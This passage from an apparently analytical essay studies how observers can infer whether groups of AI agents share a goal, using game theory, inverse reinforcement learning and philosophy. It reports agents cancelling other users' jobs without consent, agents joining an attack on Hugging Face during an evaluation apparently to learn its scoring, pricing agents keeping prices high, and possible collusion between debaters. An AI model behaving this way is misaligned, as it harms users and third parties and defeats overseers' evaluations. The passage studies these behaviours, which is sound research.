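However, the arrangements differed in other ways besides whom the agents served. The coordinator saw every request, while each separate agent began with only those from its own user, and no team member was responsible for setting priorities. In the token environment, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

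Paliskara and colleagues then changed the procedures but kept a separate agent for each user. In the token environment, they added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but the largest teams did not. In the code environment, adding a leader that announced which request to drop and giving every agent a priority list raised the score to 97% for both models.

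At the clinic, the separate agents had often booked patients for a later day or referred them elsewhere. When they were instructed to book urgent patients the same day, use information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call, success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. Much of the original gap therefore came from poor procedures, and the experiments don't show how much came from serving different users. To measure that, researchers could give separate agents the same information and procedures, and vary only whether each is told to serve its own user or the whole group.

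The agents' actions also did not show clearly whom they were serving. In the token environment, agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved a higher total value than runs of the same scenario without it, even though the interference looks like selfishness on behalf of the agents' own users.

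## Inferring rewards by watching artificial agents

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. If it worked perfectly, an observer could infer each agent's reward separately and check whether the rewards were all the same. But many rewards can lead to the same behaviour, even with only one agent.

### One agent, many rewards

A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that the same is true of games, where any behaviour is an equilibrium if all payoffs are zero.

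In tasks with many steps, rewards that differ in less trivial ways can also be indistinguishable to an observer. For example, an agent's optimal behavior does not change if we add δφ(s′) − φ(s) to its reward for each move from state s to state s′, where δ is the discount factor and φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The δφ(s′) added when the agent arrives at a state cancels the φ(s′) subtracted when it leaves, because the subtraction comes one step later and is discounted by δ. Over an endless run, only −φ(first state) remains, which the agent cannot influence. Researchers call this potential-based shaping, but φ is unrelated to the potential P of a game.

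An observer can reduce this ambiguity by watching the same agent in a second environment, where its actions lead to different states. A reward with additions tailored to the first environment will usually predict the wrong behaviour in the second.

### What a partner hides

Suppose an agent follows the logit rule with precision β, while its partner has a fixed policy and chooses action b with probability ν(b). If R(a, b) is the agent's reward, its average reward from action a is

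r̄(a) = Σ_b ν(b) R(a, b),

and it chooses a with probability

μ(a) = exp(β r̄(a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β r̄(a′)).

The denominator is the same for every action, so it disappears when we divide the probability of one action by that of another. Taking logarithms gives

r̄(a) − r̄(a′) = (1/β) log(μ(a) / μ(a′)).

An observer who knows β can therefore recover the agent's average rewards up to a constant. The individual rewards behind these averages remain hidden.

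In the stag hunt with β = 1, an agent whose partner hunts stag half the time hunts stag 27% of the time. The observer can infer that stag is worth 1 less than hare on average. The true rewards make stag worth 1 more than hare when the partner hunts stag and 3 less when the partner hunts hare. The average would be the same if these two differences were swapped, but the agent would then want to do the opposite of its partner.

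If the partner starts hunting stag 90% of the time, the first kind of agent hunts stag 65% of the time and the second kind only 7%. Two partner policies are enough to recover both differences here. But no partner policy reveals the nonstrategic term, which adds the same amount to the average rewards of both actions.

### Rewards that fit an equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the whole set of rewards that fit an observed equilibrium. If two error-free agents both hunt stag, we can conclude only that neither would gain by switching alone. Their choices don't restrict what the rewards could be in outcomes that neither could reach by switching alone.

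In one example reward table from Freihaut and Ramponi, each agent gets 2 when both hunt stag and −10 when both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter −1. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, but so are the two outcomes in which the agents choose differently. The observed behaviour therefore fits a game with different incentives from a stag hunt. This problem is worse with several agents than with one. A single agent's optimal policies all bring the same total reward, but different equilibria can have different values, so a reward that fits one equilibrium may be a poor guide to another.

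Noisy choices narrow the set of possible rewards. Suppose two agents each get 3 if they hunt stag together, 1 if they hunt hare together and 0 otherwise. One has β = 0.5 and hunts stag 78% of the time, and the other has β = 1 and hunts stag 89% of the time. An observer who knows both values of β, and also knows that the agents' payoffs are mirror images, can treat them as one agent facing two different partners. This gives two equations for the same two unknowns, which the observer can solve to find that stag is better by 3 against a stag hunter and hare is better by 1 against a hare hunter.

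Noise does not always make the equilibrium unique, although Freihaut and Ramponi also argue that it does. At β = 10, our stag hunt has one noisy equilibrium near both agents hunting stag and another near both hunting hare. The equations above still hold at whichever equilibrium the agents play.

Stronger assumptions can make a reward identifiable up to a constant. Freihaut and Ramponi show this for zero-sum games in which each reward is a sum of two parts, one for each agent's action. The game with good and bad actions from Candogan and colleagues is of this kind. With β = 1, each agent picks the good action 73% of the time, so an observer can infer that picking it raises that agent's own reward by 1. If the game is zero-sum, it must also lower the other agent's reward by 1. The zero-sum assumption fixes the nonstrategic term, which an observer could not infer from the agent's own choices.

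If the observer instead assumes a team reward, the same choices imply that each good action is worth 1 to both agents, and this reward is also unique up to a constant. The observer cannot tell from the behaviour which assumption is correct.

In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also assume a zero-sum game, with payoffs that are weighted sums of known features. If the agents have m and n actions, their noisy choices give m + n − 2 equations for the weights. An observer can identify the weights if and only if the number of independent equations equals the number of weights. If each agent has ten actions, the observer can recover at most 18 weights, while an unrestricted payoff table has 100 entries.

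Barbara and colleagues recommend finding all the payoffs that fit the agents' behavior before choosing among them, much as revealed-preference tests ask whether any suitable utility function exists. Even this set can be impossible to learn from samples. If an agent never takes an action, that action may be worse than the alternatives. But if the agents are at an exact equilibrium and one takes the action even once in a billion rounds, the action must be just as good as the alternatives it uses. A realistic sample would look the same in both cases. Barbara and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing for approximate equilibria, or by assuming a minimum probability for every action the agents use.

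They also suggest that an observer who knows the game has a potential can add this as a constraint afterwards. That is reasonable if the knowledge comes from another source. If the observer adds the constraint only because some of the remaining payoffs satisfy it, the potential is not evidence of a shared goal.

### Caring about other agents' rewards

Instead of choosing between individual rewards and a team reward, an observer can estimate how much each agent cares about the others. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give each of n agents an intrinsic reward rᵢ, which depends on the state and its own action, and an altruism weight λᵢ. The reward it pursues is

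Rᵢ = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) Σ_{k≠i} rₖ(s, aₖ).

An agent with a weight of 0 is selfish, and one with a negative weight is rewarded for harming the others. If every agent has a weight of n − 1, they all pursue the sum of the intrinsic rewards, which is a team reward.

In a game with a single state, an observer cannot infer altruism from the agents' choices. The other agents' intrinsic rewards depend only on their own actions, so the altruism term is nonstrategic, and agents make the same choices whether their altruism weights are 0 or n − 1. The term can affect choices only if an agent's action changes the states that the others will face.

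Suppose a cook can keep a tomato, for an intrinsic reward of 1, or pass it to a partner, who gets 4 from using it. The cook passes the tomato. It may have an altruism weight of 0.5, which makes passing worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, or it may be selfish but get an intrinsic reward of 2 from passing tomatoes. Now pair the cook with someone who gets only 1 from using the tomato. Passing is worth 0.5 to the altruistic cook, which therefore keeps the tomato, but it is still worth 2 to the selfish cook, which passes it.

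Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that shaping leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous when observers watch only one group, even if they know the altruism weights. Watching the agent in a second group helps because different partners behave differently, which changes the states that the agent's actions lead to. As with a second environment, additions to the rewards that cancel in one group usually don't cancel in the other.

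According to their main theorem, an observer can recover the altruism weights exactly, and the intrinsic rewards up to constants, if each agent appears in two groups that differ enough in this way. In two-agent games, observing three agents in three pairs can be enough. The theorem's formal condition is too weak, since a game with one state satisfies it. The proof also needs the other agents' expected rewards to vary between states.

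The theorem also assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and that an agent's altruism weight is the same towards everyone. Without the second assumption, a cook that passed tomatoes to both partners could have a weight of 0.5 towards the first and 2 towards the second. An observer who can pick a new weight for each group can explain much more behaviour after the fact, like an economist who can pick a new balance of power for each of a couple's purchases.

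Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their methods on randomly generated games with 512 states. Three of four agents played at a time, so there were four possible groups. Their main method first estimates the agents' policies and then looks for rewards under which those policies would be nearly optimal. The method's error in the altruism weights was 0.024 with data from all four groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group, on a scale where random guessing has an error of 1.

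A second method assumes the agents play an exact noisy equilibrium. Its error was 0.040 with four groups and only 0.059 with one, so extra groups do not always make a large difference. But this method was slower and became less reliable in games with four players.

Another experiment used a simulated kitchen in which two of three chefs worked at a time. The first chef got an intrinsic reward for delivering soup, the second for both cooking and delivering it, and the third for cooking it. All three had altruism weights between −0.25 and 0. The error in the estimated altruism weights was 0.008 with data from all three pairs and 0.076 with data from one pair.

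The researchers then used the inferred rewards to create AI partners with altruism weights that the chefs had never shown. When the rewards came from three pairs, the partners affected the chefs' welfare almost exactly as intended. With a rival method that used one pair, making the AI nominally more altruistic did not help the chefs and sometimes harmed them. The test was demanding because the inferred rewards had to work under new conditions without revision. However, all the observed agents were simulations built to follow the altruism model, so the experiments do not show whether other agents have stable altruism weights.

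In a Markov potential game, agents that all maximised the potential Φ would behave like agents that each maximised an individual reward. Observing the agents with new partners would count as evidence against a shared goal only if whoever proposed that goal had said in advance how Φ depends on who is in the group.

### Choosing what the agent responds to

An observer who controls one of the agents can deliberately vary that agent's policy. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader that commits to a policy and a follower that responds by the logit rule. The leader doesn't know the follower's reward and wants to learn enough about it to choose a good policy. Its loss is how much less it earns with its estimate than it could have earned if it had known the follower's reward.

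Bergerault and colleagues proved that watching a single pair of policies can leave a substantial loss, however much data the leader collects. In a simple version of their proof, the leader and the follower each choose left or right. One possible follower gains 1/2 by matching the leader and loses 1/2 by mismatching, and another does the reverse. If the leader always tosses a fair coin, both followers choose left half the time, so the leader can't tell which one it faces even after a billion observations.

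Suppose the leader gets a reward of 1 whenever the follower chooses left, and the follower's β is 2. The leader should always choose left with the first follower and always choose right with the second. If it does, either follower will choose left 88% of the time. If the leader guesses wrong about which follower it faces, the follower will choose left only 12% of the time. If the leader keeps tossing a coin, the follower will choose left 50% of the time. The leader could have found out which follower it faced by always choosing left for a few rounds.

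Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm selects such probes automatically. After a warm-up phase, it repeatedly estimates the follower's reward and tries the leader policy that should be most informative given that estimate. With K interactions, the loss is at most roughly proportional to 1/√K, so halving this bound takes about four times as many interactions. They proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the hardest games. The warm-up can be long because the number of interactions it needs grows exponentially with the follower's precision and the size of its rewards.

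In a simulation where a ranger patrol inferred a poacher's rewards, the algorithm roughly matched or beat all the alternatives, including some that had the advantage of data from a precomputed equilibrium.

The stag hunt with turns and payments showed the same thing without statistics. More rounds of simultaneous choices give more precise estimates of how often each choice occurs, but only changing the conditions can separate two explanations that predict the same frequencies.

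The change also has to involve a choice that can differ between the hypotheses. No probe of a follower can distinguish individual rewards from a team reward, because the follower takes the leader's policy as given, so the nonstrategic term cancels. Likewise, with turns and payments, only agent 1's choices differed between the hypotheses.

An observer could therefore make the agent under study the leader and pair it with a program that copies its choice. With β = 1, an agent with individual rewards then compares 4 for stag with 3 for hare, and hunts stag 73% of the time. An agent with the team reward P compares 1 for stag with 3 for hare, and hunts stag 12% of the time. Over ten trials, the agent would hunt stag about seven times on average under individual rewards and about once under the team reward.

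An observer can also tell the two kinds of reward apart by asking the agent for a payment. Suppose the agent is hunting hare, and the observer will move its partner from hare to stag unless the agent pays 1.5. The agent pays 18% of the time under individual rewards and 82% under the team reward.

Bergerault and colleagues' leader only has to predict how the follower will respond, and it could predict every response correctly without knowing whether its own choices help or harm the follower.

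### Treating "team" as a hypothesis

Cognitive scientists have taken a more direct approach, in which an observer assigns probabilities to two hypotheses, that the agents are a team and that they are individuals, and updates those probabilities as the agents act. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each hypothesis after an action is proportional to its earlier probability times the probability of that action if the hypothesis is true. The observer therefore needs a model of how teams behave and another of how individuals behave.

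*Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues, 2016) studied pairs of players who moved around a grid and scored points by reaching their own goals. In the cooperative model, each player imagines a single "group-agent" that controls both players and maximises a weighted sum of their rewards, then carries out its own part of the joint plan. In the competitive model, each player plays its best response to a partner it expects to reason less deeply. The simplest such partner heads for its own goal and ignores the other player.

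In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) extended the method to larger groups, where some agents may team up against others. They showed 37 people nine scenes in which three hunters moved towards stags and hares. A hare was worth 1 point to whoever caught it, while a stag was worth 20 points, split between the hunters who cornered it together. After a few moves, people judged who was cooperating with whom, and their judgements closely matched the algorithm's. This is good evidence about how people interpret such scenes, but it doesn't show that the interpretations are correct, because people may share the algorithm's assumptions about teams.

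Later systems use similar inferences to help agents work together. Wu, Wang and colleagues apply them in *Too many cooks* to decide when agents should share a task and when they should divide the work. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that infers which skill its teammate is currently using. The method assumes that the other agent is a teammate. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of model by proposing one and adjusting it to the case, but still assumes that the observed agent acts rationally according to the chosen model.

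We can test how much the result depends on the model of a team by applying the method to our stag hunt. Suppose the observer starts out thinking a team and individuals are equally likely, then sees one agent make the same choice in five separate rounds. Let β be 1. Individuals expect a partner that picks at random, so they hunt stag 27% of the time. The table compares three models of a team.

| How the observer thinks a team plans | Chance that a member hunts stag | Probability of "team" after five stags | Probability of "team" after five hares |
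|---|---|---|---|
| Joint plan to maximise the total payoff | 88% | 99.7% | 0.01% |
| Joint plan to maximise P | 15% | 5% | 68% |
| Each member has the reward P but plans as an individual would | 27% | 50% | 50% |

With the first model, which adds up the agents' rewards as Shum and colleagues do, five choices of stag make the observer almost certain that the agents are a team. With the second, the same five choices are evidence against a team. With the third, the probability of a team stays at 50% however many rounds the observer sees, because each choice is as likely under a team reward of P as under individual rewards.

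The method works in the first case because the observer has assumed both what the team wants and that its members plan together. Even then, the observer's near-certainty can be mistaken. Two agents with individual rewards who have learned to expect stag from each other will also hunt stag, but the observer's model of individuals leaves this out. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues similarly acknowledge that when two players both reach their goals in a coordination game, they may just have been lucky, so their success is weak evidence of their intentions.

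A different experiment can solve the problem, but adding more models of teams does not if the observer still sees only simultaneous choices. Suppose the agent under study chooses first and its partner copies it. If the agent then chooses stag five times, the probability of individual rewards, compared with the third model of a team, rises from 50% to 99.99%. The observer must keep P fixed for this comparison, since a new team reward that favours stag would fit the five choices just as well.

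## Saying that a group of AI agents has a goal

A team reward may fit the behaviour of a group of AI agents, but whether the group therefore has a goal depends on what it means for a group to have one. Philosophers have long disagreed about this, mostly with companies, committees and states in mind.

### What a group goal could be

On one account, a group has a goal if attributing that goal to it predicts what it does. This extends Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance to groups. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) describes the stance as attributing beliefs and desires to a system and predicting that it will do what would be rational given them. Any system we can predict this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* treats explanatory power as initial evidence that such descriptions of groups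 are true, but notes that false theories sometimes explain things well.

This account is most persuasive when describing the group as a whole is much simpler than the alternatives. For example, we can predict that a newspaper will cover an election without knowing what each reporter wants. We also attribute desires to other people based on their behaviour, without examining their brains, so a stricter standard for groups may seem arbitrary. But P also predicts how selfish drivers choose between roads. If predicting behaviour under fixed conditions is enough to establish a common goal, those drivers have one, even though their separate payoffs predict the same choices.

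The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter requirement. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, summarise their view as saying that a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. The members need not share any beliefs or desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) similarly defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a target or rankings of possible outcomes.

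Suppose several coding agents share a log of finished jobs and a ranked list of jobs still to do, and each agent consults both before acting. The log acts as a belief and the list as a desire. If someone adds a false entry to the log, the agents will skip a job that nobody has done, and if someone reorders the list, they will work on different jobs. Nothing in our stag hunt plays such a role, because the observer uses P in calculations but the agents need not store it.

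Other philosophers look at the members' minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) defines collective intentionality as the power of minds to be jointly directed at things such as goals and values. On this account, a group has a goal if its members intend to achieve it together or, as in team reasoning, ask what "we" should do. This distinguishes the selfish drivers from a convoy that has agreed on a route. It also allows a group to have a goal and fail to reach it, as when two hunters set out to catch a stag together but split up after a misunderstanding.

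However, this account may be too strict for artificial systems, some of which seem to pursue a goal that none of their parts has. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore start from prediction, but require a group-level description to predict more than ordinary behaviour.

### Matching behaviour under interventions

Jørgensen and colleagues ask when several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with its own goals. They compare a detailed model of the separate members with a simpler model in which the group is an agent. Two translations lead from the detailed model to the simpler one: τ turns what the members do into what the group does, such as votes into a policy, and ω turns a change to the members into a change to the group agent.

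Let y be an intervention, such as changing a payoff or fixing one agent's policy. In slightly simplified notation, the simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one if

D(τ(V); y) = D*(V*; ω(y))

for every intervention y that ω covers. V stands for the actions and outcomes in the detailed model, and V* for those in the simpler one. D(τ(V); y) is the set of probability distributions that can result from y, one for each equilibrium, and D* is the corresponding set for the simpler model.

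We can change the members, let them respond and translate the result into group terms, or we can translate the change first and let the group agent respond. Both routes must lead to the same behaviour. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the models must also match when nobody disturbs the group.

A group counts as an agent with a given goal only if it responds rationally to that goal in every context the model allows. A group can easily meet this condition if the goal makes all outcomes equally good, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if it chooses differently in at least two contexts.

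One of their examples is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. Suppose such a system recommends videos. The critic predicts the reward from each video, and its payoff depends only on how accurate its predictions are. The actor picks a video, and its payoff is the critic's prediction for that video. Neither part has the actual reward as its payoff.

Suppose a viewer finishes a short video 20% of the time and a long one 70% of the time, and the system receives a reward of 1 for each finished video. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 and 0.7, so the actor recommends the long video. If the developer starts rewarding abandoned videos instead, the predictions become 0.8 and 0.3, and the actor switches to the short one.

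A single agent that maximised the reward would make the same choices as the actor and critic together. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this match holds in a one-step system of this kind for any rewards and any effect of the actions on the viewer. Here ω leaves each change as it is, because a new reward for the system is the same new reward for the single agent. The group-level model also explains why the system has an incentive to influence the viewer, which can be missed if the actor and critic are analysed separately.

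The single-agent model contains no critic, so this match may not hold when only the critic is changed. If the developer froze the critic and then reversed the reward, the actor would keep recommending the long video, but an agent that maximised the reward would switch. The model also describes the system only after the critic has learned to predict accurately.

Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if its members never adapt their policies to anything, a result that can rule out a group goal. The proof assumes that τ preserves all the information on which the group's action depends, and that every possible change in the group-level model corresponds to some change to the members. Under these conditions, a set of programs that run on fixed timetables is not a non-trivial agent, even if the timetables are well coordinated.

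### The test in the stag hunt

We can apply this test to our two stag hunters with individual rewards. They can settle on stag or on hare, but a single controller with the reward P would always have both hunt hare. The controller model therefore fails even without an intervention.

Agents that share a reward can fail in the same way. Jørgensen and colleagues' example is in effect the Hi-Lo game, where separate agents can get stuck choosing low. If each agent instead assumed that its partner would respond optimally, both would choose high, and the pair would count as a single agent. So how the members reason can matter even if we define agency by behaviour.

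The team-reward hypothesis does better than the controller hypothesis because it keeps two agents and gives each the reward P. Best responses and equilibria are the same as in the original game, so the hypothesis matches the agents' behavior both when nobody disturbs them and when we fix one agent's policy.

Now suppose a shared stag becomes worth 2 to each agent instead of 4. Hunting hare is then better whatever the partner does, so both agents hunt hare. Under the old P, both hunting stag would still be an equilibrium, so the team model fails if ω leaves P unchanged. It passes if ω replaces P with a new potential that assigns −1 to a shared stag instead of 1.

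More generally, if a shared stag is worth v to each agent, the new potential assigns it v − 3. Stating this formula in advance would be a real prediction, as with the fines in the dilemma.

Jørgensen and colleagues place almost no restrictions on ω, because they think suitable restrictions depend on the context. ω also does not have to cover every intervention. Someone who wants to defend P can therefore rewrite it after each change, or exclude changes that cause problems for it, such as letting the agents take turns. The claim that the pair has the goal P becomes testable once its proponent has said which changes ω covers and what ω does with each.

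### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues tested a mapping of this kind in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country voted on how much it should pollute. Each citizen benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point but suffered from the world total. The group-level model treated each country as one agent with the payoff

Aq − Bq² − DQ²,

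where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world total, and A, B and D describe the country's preferences.

The interventions reduced individual citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to learn ω, which describes how each intervention changes the countries' preferences. They then tested the network's predictions on 500 other interventions. The baseline in the table predicts that the interventions have no effect.

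| Voting rule | Prediction error | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

Under VCG, citizens report their preferences, and payments make honest reporting their best choice. The country then chooses the pollution level with the highest total payoff for its citizens. The sum of the citizens' payoffs has exactly the assumed form, so each country behaves like one agent, and the remaining error comes from imperfect learning. Under median voting, a country is not guaranteed to behave like one agent, but the model still predicted the results well.

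Under the random dictator rule, one citizen drawn at random decides for the whole country. Each draw gives the country a coherent goal, but the next draw may give it a different one. The network made a single prediction for each intervention, so it could not match outcomes that depended on the draw. A group-level model with randomly drawn preferences might have done better.

The network could assign new preferences to a country after every intervention, but only by using a rule it had already learned. This is a much stricter test than fitting a new goal to each result. But the test interventions were of the same kind as the training ones, so we do not know whether the countries would still resemble single agents if, for example, citizens could move abroad.

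### Coordination among language models

Real groups of AI agents often lack an explicit voting rule, and researchers have looked for signs of unity in how the agents coordinate. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied groups of ten agents. Each agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the group's size. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

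The task is hard for agents that all behave alike. If the target is 123, ten guesses of 12 add up to 120, which is too low, and ten guesses of 13 add up to 130, which is too high. The group can succeed if seven agents guess 12 and three guess 13.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a job and a personality. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what others might guess and adjust one's own guesses to complement the group.

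To measure coordination, Riedl looked for synergy, meaning information that the agents' guesses provide together but not separately. One of the measures is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each individual guess provides.

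Riedl found positive synergy on this measure under all three prompts, after correcting for the values that shuffled data would produce. The evidence came from pooling many groups. Only about 3.5% of individual groups reached the 5% significance level, no more than we would expect by chance. Agents with personas developed more distinct roles than those with the plain prompt, and agents also told to think about others developed the most distinct roles. This last prompt was the only one under which the guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably helped to predict the group's next error.

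Even so, the groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy (the information that agents' guesses have in common) predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. In a repeat of the experiment with other models, groups using a small Llama model succeeded at most 14% of the time, while groups using one of three more capable models succeeded 51% to 75% of the time.

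These results are evidence of coordination, but not of a shared reward that emerged from it. In every prompt, the agents' stated goal was to help the group reach the number, so groups that coordinated closely had the same stated goal as groups that did not. Riedl describes synergy as a structural property of the interactions and notes that it can arise in very simple systems.

Two players can have high synergy even when one wins whenever the other loses. Suppose two players of matching pennies start with two heads, and the loser of each round turns over its coin. The coins then alternate between matching and differing. If V records whether they match, we can predict its next value with certainty from its current value, which therefore provides 1 bit of information. Over the full cycle of four rounds, seeing only one coin doesn't help us predict whether the coins will match next. S is therefore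 1 bit, the highest possible value for a yes-or-no outcome.

A researcher could look for a shared reward by giving the agents different goals, or leaving the goal out of the prompts, and seeing which reward function predicted their guesses.

### Stated reasons and internal evidence

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning, which can provide evidence about their goals that is missing from their actions. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some gave up their own runs to inform others. METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, investigated the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents' most common written reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation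 was scored.

An agent might give up its run for others without being part of a team. If it already expects to fail, it loses little by stopping, and training may have taught it to help others whatever the group is trying to achieve. The stated reason for joining the attack also fits agents that each wanted to pass their own test. Such agents would have similar rewards and could use the same information, but they would not share a reward, because one could pass while another failed.

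The reasons an agent states may not be its actual reasons for acting. One of Riedl's agents justified its guess by citing its experience of "corraling cattle", which came from its assigned persona. Agents also wrote about what their partners might guess, but the prompt had told them to think about this. A researcher can test whether such text affects an agent's actions by changing it and watching what the agent does next, as Fish and colleagues did with their pricing agents' plans. If the action changes, the text had some influence, though it may still leave out other causes.

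Evidence from inside an agent could reveal the nonstrategic term, which cannot be inferred from simultaneous choices. Suppose each stag hunter is an actor-critic system whose critic predicts a reward for every combination of the two agents' actions. The critic's prediction for hunting hare depends on what the partner does if the developer trained it on P, but not if the developer trained it on individual rewards.

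Many agents do not store this information. A critic that learned only how much better one action is than another would be the same under both rewards. In a language model without a separate critic, researchers would have to find an internal state that tracked the group's success, then alter it and check whether the agent's choices changed as they would if the state were a goal. *Can AI systems have free will?* mentions the view that whether AI systems have stable states of this kind is largely an empirical question.

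### Replacing, retraining or paying one agent

The difference between individual rewards and a team reward matters in practice when somebody wants to change the group. Suppose an operator can replace or retrain agent 2 in the stag hunt, or change what agent 1 earns. In the table, agent 1 knows about each change, and the team reward, if there is one, remains the old P.

| Change | Individual rewards | Fixed team reward P |
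|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses its new partner: one always hunts stag, the other always hunts hare | Picks the stag hunter, for a reward of 4 instead of 3 | Picks the hare hunter, for a reward of 3 instead of 1 |
| The operator retrains agent 2 to copy agent 1's choice | Agent 1 hunts stag | Agent 1 hunts hare |
| A shared stag becomes worth 2 to agent 1 instead of 4 | Agent 1 always hunts hare | Agent 1 still hunts stag if its partner is likely enough to |

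If the operator chose the new partner, agent 1 would respond to it in the same way under both hypotheses. Letting agent 1 choose the partner is informative because its choice determines what the partner does, as in active probing.

For the pay cut, a defender of the team reward could say in advance that the team reward is P plus any gain or loss of money. Agent 1 would then always hunt hare under both hypotheses, but agent 2's behavior would differ between them, as in the test with a private bonus. Agent 2 still hunts stag under individual rewards if it is confident that agent 1 will. Under the team reward with money, it hunts hare even if it is certain that agent 1 will hunt stag, because a shared stag is now worth −1 to the team and a mismatch is worth 0.

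After the pay cut, every best response would fit a common reward of 0 when both agents hunt stag, 2.5 when both hunt hare, 1 when only agent 2 hunts stag and −0.5 when only agent 1 does. But someone who recalculates the team reward after each change cannot fill in the table beforehand, and an operator deciding whether to cut the pay needs a prediction before the agents respond.

The operator also needs to know where the goal is stored. If each agent has its own copy of a team reward, retraining one agent leaves the other copies unchanged, and the group no longer shares a reward. If the agents follow a common list of priorities, one edit can redirect them all, and a replacement agent adopts the goal by reading the list. But if the goal is only a potential that an observer has calculated, the operator has to change the agents' separate incentives to change the goal.

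Misjudging the agents' goal can lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose a regulator concludes from high prices that two pricing agents share the goal of maximising joint profit, and orders each seller to instruct its agent to maximise that seller's own profit. The order may not lower prices, because the GPT-4 agents that kept prices high in the experiments by Fish and colleagues already had such instructions. Restricting an agent's access to its rivals' past prices might be more effective, since Keppo and colleagues found lower prices when one agent had less of this information than the other.

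In other cases, safety depends on the agents not sharing a goal. In AI debate, two agents argue against each other to help a judge find the truth, and this can fail if they collude. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like their proof about members that never adapt could help rule out collusion. That proof does not cover debaters that adapt to each other, so a developer would need another test for them. The developer could let a debater choose, without penalty, whether its opponent receives a useful piece of evidence. A debater that wants only to win would withhold the evidence if it made the opponent more likely to win, while one that wants the opponent to succeed would hand it over.
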